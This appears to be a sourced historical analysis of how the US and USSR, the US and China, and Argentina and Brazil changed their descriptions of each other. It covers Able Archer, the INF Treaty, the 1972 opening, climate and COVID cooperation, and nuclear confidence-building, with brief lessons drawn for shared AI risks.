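In a 1982 radio address, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that later became famous in Geneva (Reagan Library, 1982). He agreed with anti-nuclear protesters about the danger and told them he was with them, but he rejected their proposal that both sides freeze their arsenals. He argued that America had to build more weapons because only a balance of power would prevent war.

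In his *"Evil Empire" Speech*, Reagan (1983) attacked the shared-risk frame more directly, warning evangelical Christians not to blame both sides equally or call the arms race "a giant misunderstanding". He spoke admiringly of a father who would rather see his daughters die believing in God than grow up under communism. But he also said he wanted to persuade Soviet leaders of America's peaceful intentions, and proposed halving both sides' long-range ballistic missiles.

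Reagan (1983) praised Kennedy's American University speech in his July *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction*. The Able Archer exercise took place four months later, so it can't explain why Reagan began to use the language of shared danger.

Andropov used similar words. In June 1983 he told Harriman in Moscow that war might come through miscalculation, and called this danger a "common foe" of both countries. Relations got worse anyway. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In November the first of the new American missiles arrived in Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks about them. Both leaders had described a shared danger that year, but neither had offered a concession large enough to improve relations.

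### How dangerous was Able Archer?

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded western Europe, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version used new message formats and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to full alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders mistook it for preparations for a real attack.

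The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, argues that the danger of nuclear war was real. American intelligence detected an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising his own side's readiness in response. He later wondered what would have happened if American forces had gone on alert too. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence, conducted more than 75 interviews and concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger".

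*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses archives from the Soviet Union's former allies to argue that Soviet leaders never expected an attack during Able Archer, NATO's November 1983 exercise. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew the scenario and described it as an exercise. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which would have been unlikely if commanders had feared an attack. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, discussed domestic matters at its next meeting. Much of the case for a near miss relies on one source, Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain.

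Miles has better evidence than the advisory board about the top Soviet leaders, because a belief that war was imminent should have left traces in meetings and memoirs. The board relied mainly on Western records and interviews, which show what Americans feared the Soviets believed. But the main Soviet intelligence archives remain closed, and former officials may have reasons to play down a scare. Miles also accepts that some Soviet units raised their alert level. A local clash could have been dangerous even if nobody in the Politburo was thinking about war.

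Reagan's reaction matters more for explaining his next speech, but the evidence about it is also mixed. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled that Reagan thought the fear was either strange paranoia or an act, and that he should ignore it in either case. The diary is stronger evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time. Other documents from the National Security Archive suggest that he came to think Soviet leaders might really be scared, and wanted to meet them to find out. In 2025 the State Department removed McFarlane's recollection and Perroots's warning from its official history, after a court fight over the original of Perroots's report.

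### From the 1984 address to the INF Treaty

On 19 November 1983, a day after Reagan's diary entry, his advisers discussed the need for a speech to clarify policy towards Moscow. Reagan gave the speech on 16 January 1984. He quoted Kennedy on common interests, called war a common enemy and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, chatting with an American couple about their children (Reagan Library, 1984). He proposed that each side give advance notice of missile tests and major exercises.

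Reagan gave a more practical reason in his diary that evening, writing that the speech would counter Soviet propaganda that he was insincere about peace while leaving the door open to the Soviets, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The speech pleased America's European allies, and West German aides said their foreign minister had danced for joy as he read it. TASS, the Soviet news agency, dismissed it as propaganda and said it showed no change in American policy.

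TASS had a point, since Reagan had offered little new on the main weapons in dispute. He himself said that cooperation was built on "deeds, not words". The two governments agreed in January 1985 to start new arms talks, two months before Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader, so relations had begun to recover without him. They did not sign a major treaty for almost three years after that.

At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the same statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985), they promised not to seek military superiority and planned to study centres for reducing nuclear risk, which their governments agreed in 1987 to set up. But documents from the National Security Archive (2005) show that the leaders described the summit differently at home. Gorbachev emphasised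 the sentence about nuclear war, while Reagan presented the meeting as a victory in which he had refused to give up his planned missile defences, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

Reagan had been saying since 1982, in almost the same words, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The statement had no obvious effect on Moscow then, or when he repeated it in his 1984 State of the Union address, which the Council for a Livable World's *Reagan on Nuclear War* quotes. At the 1985 Geneva summit it became a joint position, which officials in both countries could cite when they argued for arms control. Even so, the leaders' next summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program.

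A missile treaty became possible in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that Reagan first accept limits on SDI. That December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They repeated the Geneva sentence in a summit statement (Los Angeles Times, *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*, 1987). The sentence had barely changed in five years, so something else must explain why Gorbachev accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

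### Soviet economic decline

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in a 2000 article that the Soviet Union could no longer afford its rivalry with the West, and that new ideas about peace appealed to its leaders largely because they offered a way to retreat from it. Soviet growth had slowed sharply since the 1970s, and the armed forces took a far larger share of the economy than in the United States. The country was also falling behind in technology, partly because it was cut off from the international production networks that were making Western companies more efficient.

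Economic decline explains why Soviet leaders wanted to save money, and why even some conservatives and generals accepted cuts, but it explains the timing less well. The economy was already in trouble in 1979, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and in 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks. A declining power can also try to hold on to what it has, as Andropov largely did. The historian Robert English similarly objected that other candidates for the leadership might have responded very differently to the same economic problems.

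Many Americans, like Reagan himself, give more credit to his arms build-up. In January 1984 he said that Soviet leaders would compromise only if they got something in return, and that America now had something to offer. The INF Treaty partly supports him, because NATO's new missiles gave Moscow a reason to trade away its own. But those missiles were already in Europe in 1984 and 1985, and Gorbachev did not drop his condition on SDI until 1987. American pressure may have been necessary for the deal but not sufficient.

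### Ideas and expert networks

Others think that Gorbachev's choices came from new ideas about security, which experts in both blocs helped to develop. In *Ideas do not float freely*, Risse-Kappen (1994) argued that theories based on power or on domestic politics alone could not explain the particular changes in Soviet policy or the way Western governments responded. The ideas he traced included "common security", the principle that neither side could make itself safe by making the other less safe. An international commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, popularised the term in 1982. The commission's members included Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser who later worked with Gorbachev.

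Risse-Kappen also explained why the same idea had different effects in different countries. American experts could easily reach politicians but had to build a large coalition to change policy. Soviet experts had few ways to reach the leadership, but one receptive leader could adopt their ideas quickly. Jeffrey Checkel made a related argument about scholars at Soviet research institutes, who had questioned official views of the West for years. They gained influence when Gorbachev came to power wanting new policies and promoted people who already had some to propose.

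The Pugwash network of experts is named after the Canadian fishing village where 22 scientists from East and West first met in 1957. They were responding to a manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein, who had asked people to think of themselves as members of one species in danger. Pugwash became one of the earliest examples of track-two dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. Participants could discuss technical problems in private, though Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend.

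Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces the influence of Pugwash and similar groups. At a 1962 meeting in London, American and Soviet scientists suggested monitoring underground nuclear tests with sealed automatic stations. Khrushchev soon offered to accept a few stations, but the offer did not settle the dispute over inspections. In the 1960s American scientists also tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet officials at first thought it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon, but they agreed to strict limits in 1972.

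Evangelista's best example is from 1986. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests the previous August, but the United States had refused to join. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, arranged for private American scientists to install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, one of the country's most secret military sites. Khrushchev had feared a generation earlier that inspectors would expose Soviet weakness, but Gorbachev's government allowed these measurements and, in 1987, accepted inspections of its missile bases under the INF Treaty.

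Gorbachev got specific proposals from the networks, so he did not have to invent an alternative to confrontation. The networks do less to explain why he listened, since Pugwash had been meeting for 28 years when he took office, and earlier leaders had often ignored its advice or used it for propaganda. The United States also kept testing nuclear weapons throughout the Soviet moratorium, so the scientists had not persuaded Reagan.

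These explanations can be combined. Economic decline gave Soviet leaders a reason to change course, and the idea of common security suggested one direction. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 may have made that idea more persuasive by showing Gorbachev how much damage even a single reactor could do. Wohlforth himself later wrote, with Nina Tannenwald, *The Role of Ideas and the End of the Cold War*, an introduction to five articles that tried to specify more rigorously how ideas had affected the outcome.

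### Costly signals

Neither explanation shows why Americans believed Gorbachev. Soviet leaders had talked about peace for decades, and a hostile leader would have done the same. Andrew Kydd, who studies trust between states, argues that Gorbachev won Americans' trust by sending costly signals, which are actions that a hostile state would be unwilling to take and that are therefore evidence of good intentions.

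Giving up weapons can reveal more about a leader's intentions than a peaceful speech. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet leader only wants security and an 80 per cent chance that he wants to expand. A leader who only wants security would give a peaceful speech 90 per cent of the time, and an expansionist would do so 80 per cent of the time. After hearing such a speech, the official should raise the estimated chance that the leader only wants security from 20 to 22 per cent. If the leader instead gave up weapons that would be useful in an attack, which a security-seeker would do 80 per cent of the time and an expansionist only 10 per cent, the estimate should rise from 20 to 67 per cent.

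Gorbachev's early gestures gave up too little to persuade American officials. They dismissed his test moratorium because Soviet scientists had just completed a series of tests and could start another whenever they liked. Kennedy's 1963 promise not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests had a similar weakness, since the United States had finished its own series the previous autumn.

The INF Treaty was more convincing because the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and inspectors from each side could check this. Some American critics still worried that the treaty would leave western Europe exposed to the larger Soviet army. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. Those divisions would have been among the first to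 attack in a war, so an aggressive leader would have wanted to keep them.

American leaders came to trust the Soviet Union more as they saw its behavior change. In Moscow in May 1988, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still considered the Soviet Union an evil empire, and he replied that he had been talking about "another time, another era". By then he had signed the INF Treaty, and Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan. His successor, George H. W. Bush, was more cautious and spent the first months of 1989 reviewing policy toward the Soviet Union. His administration became much more trusting later that year, when Gorbachev let communist governments in eastern Europe fall without sending in troops.

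Kydd's account explains why these actions worked when years of speeches had not, but it does not explain why Gorbachev was willing to take them. Economic weakness also makes the signals harder to interpret. A leader who can no longer afford an army may cut it whatever his intentions, and might rebuild it once the economy recovers. In 1989, some of Bush's advisers suspected that Gorbachev was seeking a pause in which to make the Soviet Union a stronger rival.

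## How have the United States and China changed their descriptions of each other before?

The United States and China have changed how they describe each other several times since 1969, sometimes within two or three years. They turned from enemies into partners in 1971–72, when both feared the Soviet Union. Their responses to shared dangers other than a common enemy have been mixed. They cooperated on climate change, with interruptions, but blamed each other for COVID-19.

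| Change | What came first | Who drove it | The American public | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening to China, 1971–72 | The Sino-Soviet split and a decade of American rethinking | Nixon and Kissinger, Mao and Zhou | Mostly in favour beforehand | The Soviet threat ended in 1991, but engagement went on until about 2017 |
| Strategic competition, 2017 | Years of complaints about trade, hacking and China's military | American security officials | Turned against China after officials did | Survived a change of party in 2021 |
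| Climate cooperation, 2014 | Smog in China and a joint working group | Presidents and their envoys | Divided by party | Stopped and restarted with American elections and a Taiwan crisis |
| COVID-19, 2020 | An outbreak in Wuhan | Leaders and spokesmen on both sides | Views of China fell to a record low | Several years |

### The opening of 1971–72

After the communists won China's civil war in 1949, American governments tried to isolate them by refusing to recognise the new government, opposing its entry to the United Nations, and banning trade and travel. In 1954 the Pentagon even forbade the military academies to debate the policy, and West Point's team forfeited a contest on the subject (Crean 2017, *With Fear and Favor*).

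American supporters of isolating China believed that communist rule there would not last. In 1963 a State Department official, Roger Hilsman, said publicly that it would. He proposed no new policy, but his prediction weakened the case for isolation. In 1966 leading China scholars called for change at Senate hearings, and the press praised them. By the end of the decade, three other images of China competed with that of a "Red Menace" in American policy debates, according to *Constructing the New China Policy* (Hunt 2006), a review of a book by Evelyn Goh. These were a revolutionary rival to Moscow, a troubled country trying to modernise, and a resurgent power that Washington had to deal with.

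President Richard Nixon began his opening to China with small steps. Historians at the U.S. State Department date the first signals to June 1969, when he ordered looser trade controls. In February 1971 he called the country the "People's Republic of China" in an official report, which no American government had done before, and Crean notes that China's premier, Zhou Enlai, soon made his approval known. In April China invited an American table tennis team. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, visited Beijing secretly in July, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

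The Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, had been reconsidering too. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* describes how he had Nixon's inaugural address published in January 1969 and then, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border in March, asked four marshals to review the international situation. Their September report, *Our Views about the Current Situation* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 1969), treated a possible Soviet attack as the overriding question. They thought the Soviets' fear of Chinese–American unity made an attack less likely. In *Further Thoughts by Marshal Chen Yi on Sino-American Relations*, Chen (1969) went further and suggested high-level talks with no preconditions, though he admitted that his ideas were "wild". The marshals were still writing about "U.S. imperialists" when their strategy changed.

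### What the two sides said in public and in private

Kissinger and Zhou began drafting a joint statement in October 1971, according to PBS's *Shanghai Communiqué Issued*. In the final text, the *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972), each government first set out its own views. The Chinese declared that "the people want revolution", while the Americans said they supported individual freedom. The governments then agreed that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that both would oppose any other country that tried to. They did not name the Soviet Union, and they promised to make no agreements directed at other states.

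Declassified records in Burr's *Nixon's Trip to China* (2003) show that four days before the communiqué came out, Kissinger secretly told Chinese officials how many Soviet divisions, aircraft and missiles faced them. Nixon also assured Zhou that the United States would oppose Soviet aggression against China, although neither he nor Kissinger knew what the United States could do. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Chairman Mao Zedong and President Richard Nixon* (1972), Nixon said that a "new situation in the world" had brought him and Mao together, and that a country's foreign policy mattered more to him than its internal philosophy.

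Beijing wanted commitments on Taiwan as well as friendly words. In July 1971, Zhou said he was hopeful about diplomatic relations only after Kissinger told him that Washington was not advocating "two Chinas". Kissinger also promised to withdraw two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan once the Vietnam War ended. Burr (2002), in *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement*, concludes that Nixon could not have made his trip without a general understanding on Taiwan. But smaller steps had come first. Mao told Nixon that China had long refused trade and personal exchanges until the major issues were settled, and that he now saw this was a mistake.

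### How much did the common enemy matter?

The Soviet threat best explains China's part in the thaw, and American officials thought so at the time. A briefing memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library cites fear of a Russian invasion as a major reason.

The American side is harder to explain. Crean argues that Americans wanted better relations mainly because they feared a rising China, and that the Sino-Soviet split affected only the timing. Polls from the early 1960s onwards found that Americans thought China a greater threat to peace than the Soviet Union, and they still thought so a month after Nixon announced his trip. Nixon told Kissinger to start work on better relations in early February 1969, a month before the border fighting, so the fighting cannot have caused his decision. The split itself still could have, because it had been public since 1962.

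In *Constructing the U.S. Rapprochement with China, 1961-1974*, Goh asks why Washington took so long to respond to the Sino-Soviet split. She argues that by 1969 it had at least four options, and that realists could have justified any of them. One was to stand aside while the communist powers weakened each other, as Kennedy and Johnson mostly did. Another was to back Moscow against Beijing, and both presidents had considered joint military action with the Soviets against China's nuclear programme. A common enemy therefore made friendship with China useful but not inevitable. American officials first had to see China as a government they could deal with. Hunt doubts that the new ideas of the 1960s influenced Nixon, who may have acted on his own view of a world with several great powers.

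In 1971, the American public was more open to better relations with China than Nixon feared. The USC U.S.-China Institute's *Getting to Know You* reports that in April he worried his China initiative "doesn't help us with folks". *What Nixon's 1972 China Trip Says About US-China Relations Today* (Kafura, 2022) reports that 70 per cent of Americans in a May poll wanted friendlier relations. When Nixon announced his trip to China in July, two-thirds thought it was a good thing.

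An article in The Diplomat (2021) argues instead that television pictures from Beijing shifted American opinion, and that nobody in 1972 thought the summit had created an anti-Soviet front. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the secret briefing, but the first has more support. Gallup's *Nixon China Visit Game Changer* reports that the share of Americans who called the Chinese hardworking rose from 37 per cent in 1966 to 74 per cent just after the trip, and the share who called them honest from almost nothing to 20 per cent. But the two polls were six years apart, and much of the change may have come before the trip. The pictures probably improved Americans' image of Chinese people more than they increased support for the policy, which was already high.

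The new relationship soon ran into trouble. By October 1975 Chinese officials were refusing Kissinger's intelligence briefings, and Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, could not break ties with Taiwan without angering Republican conservatives. Nixon's reputation as a hawk had protected him from such critics, as later experiments on hawkish leaders suggest, but Ford lacked that protection. The two countries did not establish diplomatic relations until 1979.

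### From engagement to strategic competition

The Soviet Union's breakup in 1991 removed the original reason for the partnership. American leaders kept engaging with China for other reasons, including trade and the hope that a richer China would become freer and more cooperative. In 2005 a senior American diplomat, Robert Zoellick, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system.

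In December 2017 the first Trump administration abandoned that hope. Its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) said that engagement had rested on a premise that "turned out to be false". It called China and Russia "revisionist powers", meaning that both wanted to change the international order in their favour, and said that great power competition had returned. But it also said that neither country's intentions were necessarily fixed, and offered to cooperate where interests overlapped.

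Security officials seem to have changed their description of China before the president did. BusinessWorld's *Trump ‘America First’ national security strategy sees China, Russia as US rivals* reported that Trump did not call China a "strategic competitor" when he presented the strategy, although his aides had said he would. Many experts outside government were ready for the change. In CNAS's *Trump's NSS takes a harder line on China* (2017), analysts approved of "reframing China as a great power competitor". In Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable*, Zach Cooper and Mira Rapp-Hooper saw a possible "seismic shift" and welcomed the new view of China's intentions as more accurate. Brookings' *Was pre-Trump U.S. policy towards China based on false premises?* was less favorable and said the passage about engagement contained truisms.

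The American description of China changed quickly, but the grievances behind the change had built up for years. China had built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, and Americans had long complained about hacking and pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. President Barack Obama's administration had begun shifting military forces towards Asia in 2011 and was already competing with China in some ways, though it still described the relationship mainly as engagement.

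American public opinion of China worsened later. In 2018, with the new strategy in place, 53 per cent of Americans still viewed China favourably, one of only three majorities since Gallup began asking in 1979, according to The Diplomat's *American Views of China Drop to Record Low* (2021). On the scale Kafura uses, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), Americans' average rating of China had mostly stayed in the mid-40s for four decades, but by 2020 it had fallen to 32, about as low as ratings of the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Democrats competing for their party's nomination that year argued over who would be toughest on China. The winner, Joe Biden, kept most of Trump's tariffs and added the chip controls.

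Chinese leaders rejected the new label, and their own descriptions of the United States became harsher. In 2013 Xi Jinping proposed a "new model" of relations between major countries, based on mutual respect. After the 2017 strategy, the foreign ministry told Washington to give up its Cold War mentality. In 2023 Xi accused the United States by name of leading a Western effort to contain and suppress China.

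These two changes suggest that a president can adopt a new frame before or after the public does. Hostility may also be quicker to establish than friendship, since the opening to China took most of a decade to prepare. But two cases are too few to show this.

### A common enemy and a common danger

A common enemy is an actor who wants to harm both countries and can adapt to what they do. A common danger, such as a virus or a warming climate, has no intentions. Ronald Reagan was describing a common enemy when he told Mikhail Gorbachev that their countries would forget their differences if aliens attacked.

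The four marshals identified one advantage of having a common enemy. The Soviets worried about Chinese–American unity, so a meeting between Chinese and American leaders could make China safer before either country moved any troops. Viruses and climate change can't be deterred this way, so governments are protected from them only by what they do, such as sharing samples or cutting emissions, and each is tempted to leave the work to the other.

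A shared enemy also gives both countries someone else to blame, while in a common danger the easiest government to blame is often the potential partner. But cooperation against an enemy may not last once the enemy weakens, and it can put others at risk. The opening to China reduced the rivalry between Washington and Beijing partly by making another rivalry more complicated for Moscow. Cooperation to cut emissions or stop an epidemic poses no military threat to other countries.

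Most of the AI risks that the United States and China share are dangers rather than enemies. Criminals or terrorists who misuse AI come closer to a common enemy, although the two governments may disagree about who counts as a criminal or terrorist.

### Climate change

The United States and China at first argued over who was to blame for climate change. China and other developing countries said that rich countries had caused most of the warming and should act first. In 1997 the U.S. Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that set limits for rich countries but none for developing ones. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, American and Chinese negotiators clashed over how to check each country's promises.

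By 2014 both governments had new reasons to cooperate on climate change. China had become the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, and severe smog in Beijing had turned coal into a domestic political problem. Obama was preparing to limit emissions from power plants without waiting for Congress. Officials had been meeting in a joint climate working group since 2013, and Obama's envoy, Todd Stern, already knew his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, well.

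On 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi announced their climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about a fifth of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. The two governments also agreed on wording that asked more of rich countries while taking account of changing national circumstances. Negotiators used similar wording in the Paris Agreement of December 2015, under which each country sets its own target. The United States and China formally joined it on the same day in September 2016.

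Sceptics say each government was doing what it wanted to do anyway. Cleaner energy reduced China's smog and its dependence on imported oil, and it helped Chinese companies that made solar panels. In America, cheap natural gas was already replacing coal. When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, China stayed in. In 2020, with relations at a low point, Xi promised, without needing an American promise in return, that China would become carbon neutral before 2060.

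Each country's own interests explain the size of its target better than they explain why the two countries announced their targets together. Acting together helped Obama answer critics who said American cuts were pointless while China did nothing, and it let Xi present China as a responsible power. It also put pressure on other governments before the Paris climate conference. Describing climate change as a shared problem gave both leaders a way to defend policies they had other reasons to want.

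Events in August 2022 support this reading. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington, along with several other channels. A year earlier, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had warned that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship became a desert. But China did not drop its own climate targets. Chinese officials evidently saw the talks as something they could withhold from the Americans, and cleaner energy as something China needed.

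Xi and Biden agreed to resume the talks that November. In the Sunnylands statement of November 2023, the two governments backed a tripling of the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, set up a new working group, and said their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases, including methane. They did not promise to stop using coal. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and took the United States out of the Paris Agreement again. Obama and Biden had been able to join because they did so without a Senate vote, but this also made the agreement easy to leave.

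### COVID-19

COVID-19 could have been a clearer shared danger than climate change because it was killing people in both countries within weeks. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American companies almost immediately began using it to design vaccines. That month, Trump publicly thanked Xi and praised China's transparency.

The friendly language lasted less than two months. In March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". Beijing expelled American journalists, partly in retaliation for limits on Chinese state media in the United States. Trump accused the World Health Organization of siding with China and in July gave formal notice that America would leave it. The virus still endangered both countries, but each government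 now described the other as part of the problem.

By early 2021, Gallup found American views of China at a record low. The Diplomat reported that, among the countries Gallup asked about, Americans rated only Iran and North Korea lower. Kafura dates the start of the fall to 2018, when Trump's trade war began, so the pandemic was not the only cause. American views had recovered faster after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Days after the killings, 78 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, and two months later, in a different poll, 58 per cent did.

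### Why climate and the pandemic turned out differently

The pandemic was easier to blame on one country than climate change was, because greenhouse gases have many sources and both countries had emitted a great deal. The first known COVID-19 cases were in Wuhan, where local officials at first silenced doctors who raised the alarm. Americans had real grounds for criticism, and Chinese officials had a strong reason to resist an investigation. The 2014 Ebola epidemic, which started in neither country, suggests that origin matters. Both countries sent medical help to West Africa, although their relations were also better then.

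Climate negotiators also had more time. After failing in Copenhagen in 2009, they could try again, and in 2014 Obama and Xi could present cooperation as an achievement. In early 2020, leaders had to explain the pandemic while it was happening. Trump faced an election in November, and blaming China helped him answer criticism of his own response. Xi had to defend a political system that had allowed local officials to hide bad news.

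Existing channels also helped, but they were not the only factor. The climate envoys had a working group and had known each other for years. American and Chinese health officials had worked closely after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14. A larger staff might have learned about the COVID-19 outbreak sooner, but it could not have stopped politicians in either capital from looking for someone to blame.

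The nature of the danger and the state of relations must both have contributed to the difference between the climate and pandemic cases. The climate announcement came before the turn to strategic competition and the pandemic came after it, but the governments revived climate talks in 2021 and again in 2023, when relations were still poor.

A serious AI accident would probably look more like the pandemic than like climate change. It could spread within hours, and investigators might trace it to one company in one country. That country's government would be tempted to hide what it knew. This would make it even harder to tell an accident from an attack, the problem that Xiao Qian raised. Agreeing beforehand on whom to call and what to report would not remove that temptation, but officials would not have to start negotiating during the emergency.

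## How did Argentina and Brazil stop treating each other's nuclear programmes as a threat?

Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over a river, then showed each other their secret nuclear plants, and in 1991 agreed to inspect each other's nuclear material. They had less to overcome than most outsiders thought, because neither government seriously expected the other to have a bomb soon. Neither country was a superpower, so their case is a useful check on lessons from the Cold War.

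### Two secret programmes

In the late 1970s, the military governments of Argentina and Brazil were developing uranium enrichment, which raises the share of atoms that split easily, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both technologies can serve either a power station or a bomb. Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 or fully accepted the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. Both governments thought the global rules favoured countries that already had the bomb. They also kept some plants outside international safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

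Many foreigners expected an arms race between Argentina and Brazil. Each country's armed forces had plans for a war against the other, and in 1984 the American analyst Leonard Spector wrote that both countries were "just a few years short of acquiring weapons of mass destruction".

In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015), Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler give the fullest account of what the two governments thought. In March 2012 they brought together seven former Argentine and Brazilian officials, six in Rio de Janeiro and one by video link from Buenos Aires. They gave the officials about 200 pages of documents from the time and had scholars question them over three days, a method known as critical oral history.

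The former officials remembered some jealousy but little fear. Argentina surprised the Brazilians in November 1983 by announcing that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a hidden plant in Patagonia. But a Brazilian diplomat studied the site's power supply and concluded that it could not run a large enrichment plant. Roberto Ornstein, who handled foreign relations for Argentina's nuclear commission, compared the rivalry with Brazil to sport. He said Argentina had opened its first research reactor in 1958 before it had finished the tests, to beat Brazil by a few days.

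Some Brazilian officers wanted a bomb, but *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) finds that they never dominated policy. It also finds that the navy, which won most of the money and authority, argued against weapons and wanted reactors for submarines. According to the University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), the project behind the Rio meeting concluded that the two countries' political rivalry had never become a nuclear one.

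The editors found that the witnesses kept describing cooperation as smoother than the documents showed, perhaps because a success story helps both countries resist stricter international inspections. The witnesses also disagreed about the reaction to Argentina's announcement of a reprocessing plant in 1978. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, later Brazil's foreign minister, recalled great anxiety, while his colleague Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves said that visits by Brazilian technicians soon calmed it. But nobody has found evidence that either government had a serious weapons programme, so the witnesses are probably right that the danger was smaller than it looked from Washington.

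### From a dam to a declaration

The worst dispute was over a huge hydroelectric dam that Brazil and Paraguay planned at Itaipu on the Paraná River, 17 kilometres upstream from the Argentine border. Argentines feared that it would spoil their own plans for a dam downstream, and some imagined Brazil opening the gates to flood the Argentine plains. Between 1967 and 1979 Argentina and Brazil tried and failed four times to draft a nuclear agreement. In 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, said that nuclear talks would have to wait until the two countries had settled the Itaipu dispute.

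Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute over the Itaipu dam in October 1979. The following May, João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in Buenos Aires. Its practical results were mixed. Argentina lent Brazil uranium, which Brazil repaid in uranium, with interest, and a Brazilian company made part of an Argentine reactor. A plan for Argentina to supply metal tubes for Brazilian reactor fuel failed because nobody had consulted the company that ran the reactor.

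Raúl Alfonsín became Argentina's elected president in December 1983, after the country's military government had lost the Falklands War to Britain. In 1985 he proposed that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. That October, Brazil's foreign minister, Olavo Setúbal, passed the idea to José Sarney, Brazil's first civilian president in two decades (Setúbal, 1985, *Memorandum from Foreign Minister Olavo Setúbal to President Sarney*). Sarney's government turned it down.

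In September, a newspaper quoted Brazil's army minister as saying that the country should build nuclear weapons, and in October Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice left its route to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín knew about both incidents but went ahead with a summit at Foz do Iguaçu in November, where he also visited the Itaipu dam. Argentine witnesses say the dam visit was his idea, while a Brazilian witness remembers Sarney saying it was his own.

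The United Nations' *Joint Declaration on Nuclear Policy* (1986) records that the presidents of Argentina and Brazil restated their commitment to using nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint working group. They did not agree to any inspections.

### Opening the secret plants

| Date | Step | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|
| May 1980 | Nuclear cooperation agreement | Joint projects |
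| November 1985 | Foz do Iguaçu declaration | Nothing new at first |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu | Argentina's enrichment plant |
| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits Iperó | Brazil's enrichment plant |
| November 1988 | Sarney visits Ezeiza | Argentina's unfinished reprocessing plant |
| July 1991 | Agreement creating ABACC | All nuclear material in both countries |

In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled deep shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Ornstein thought the site unsuitable for waste, but Argentine officials saw no sign that a test was near and chose not to press the matter.

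The suspicion had some basis. Castro Neves recalled that Brazil's air force minister had proposed exploding a nuclear device on 14 March 1985, the day before the military handed over power, although he admitted that Brazil lacked the means. Figueiredo called the idea madness.

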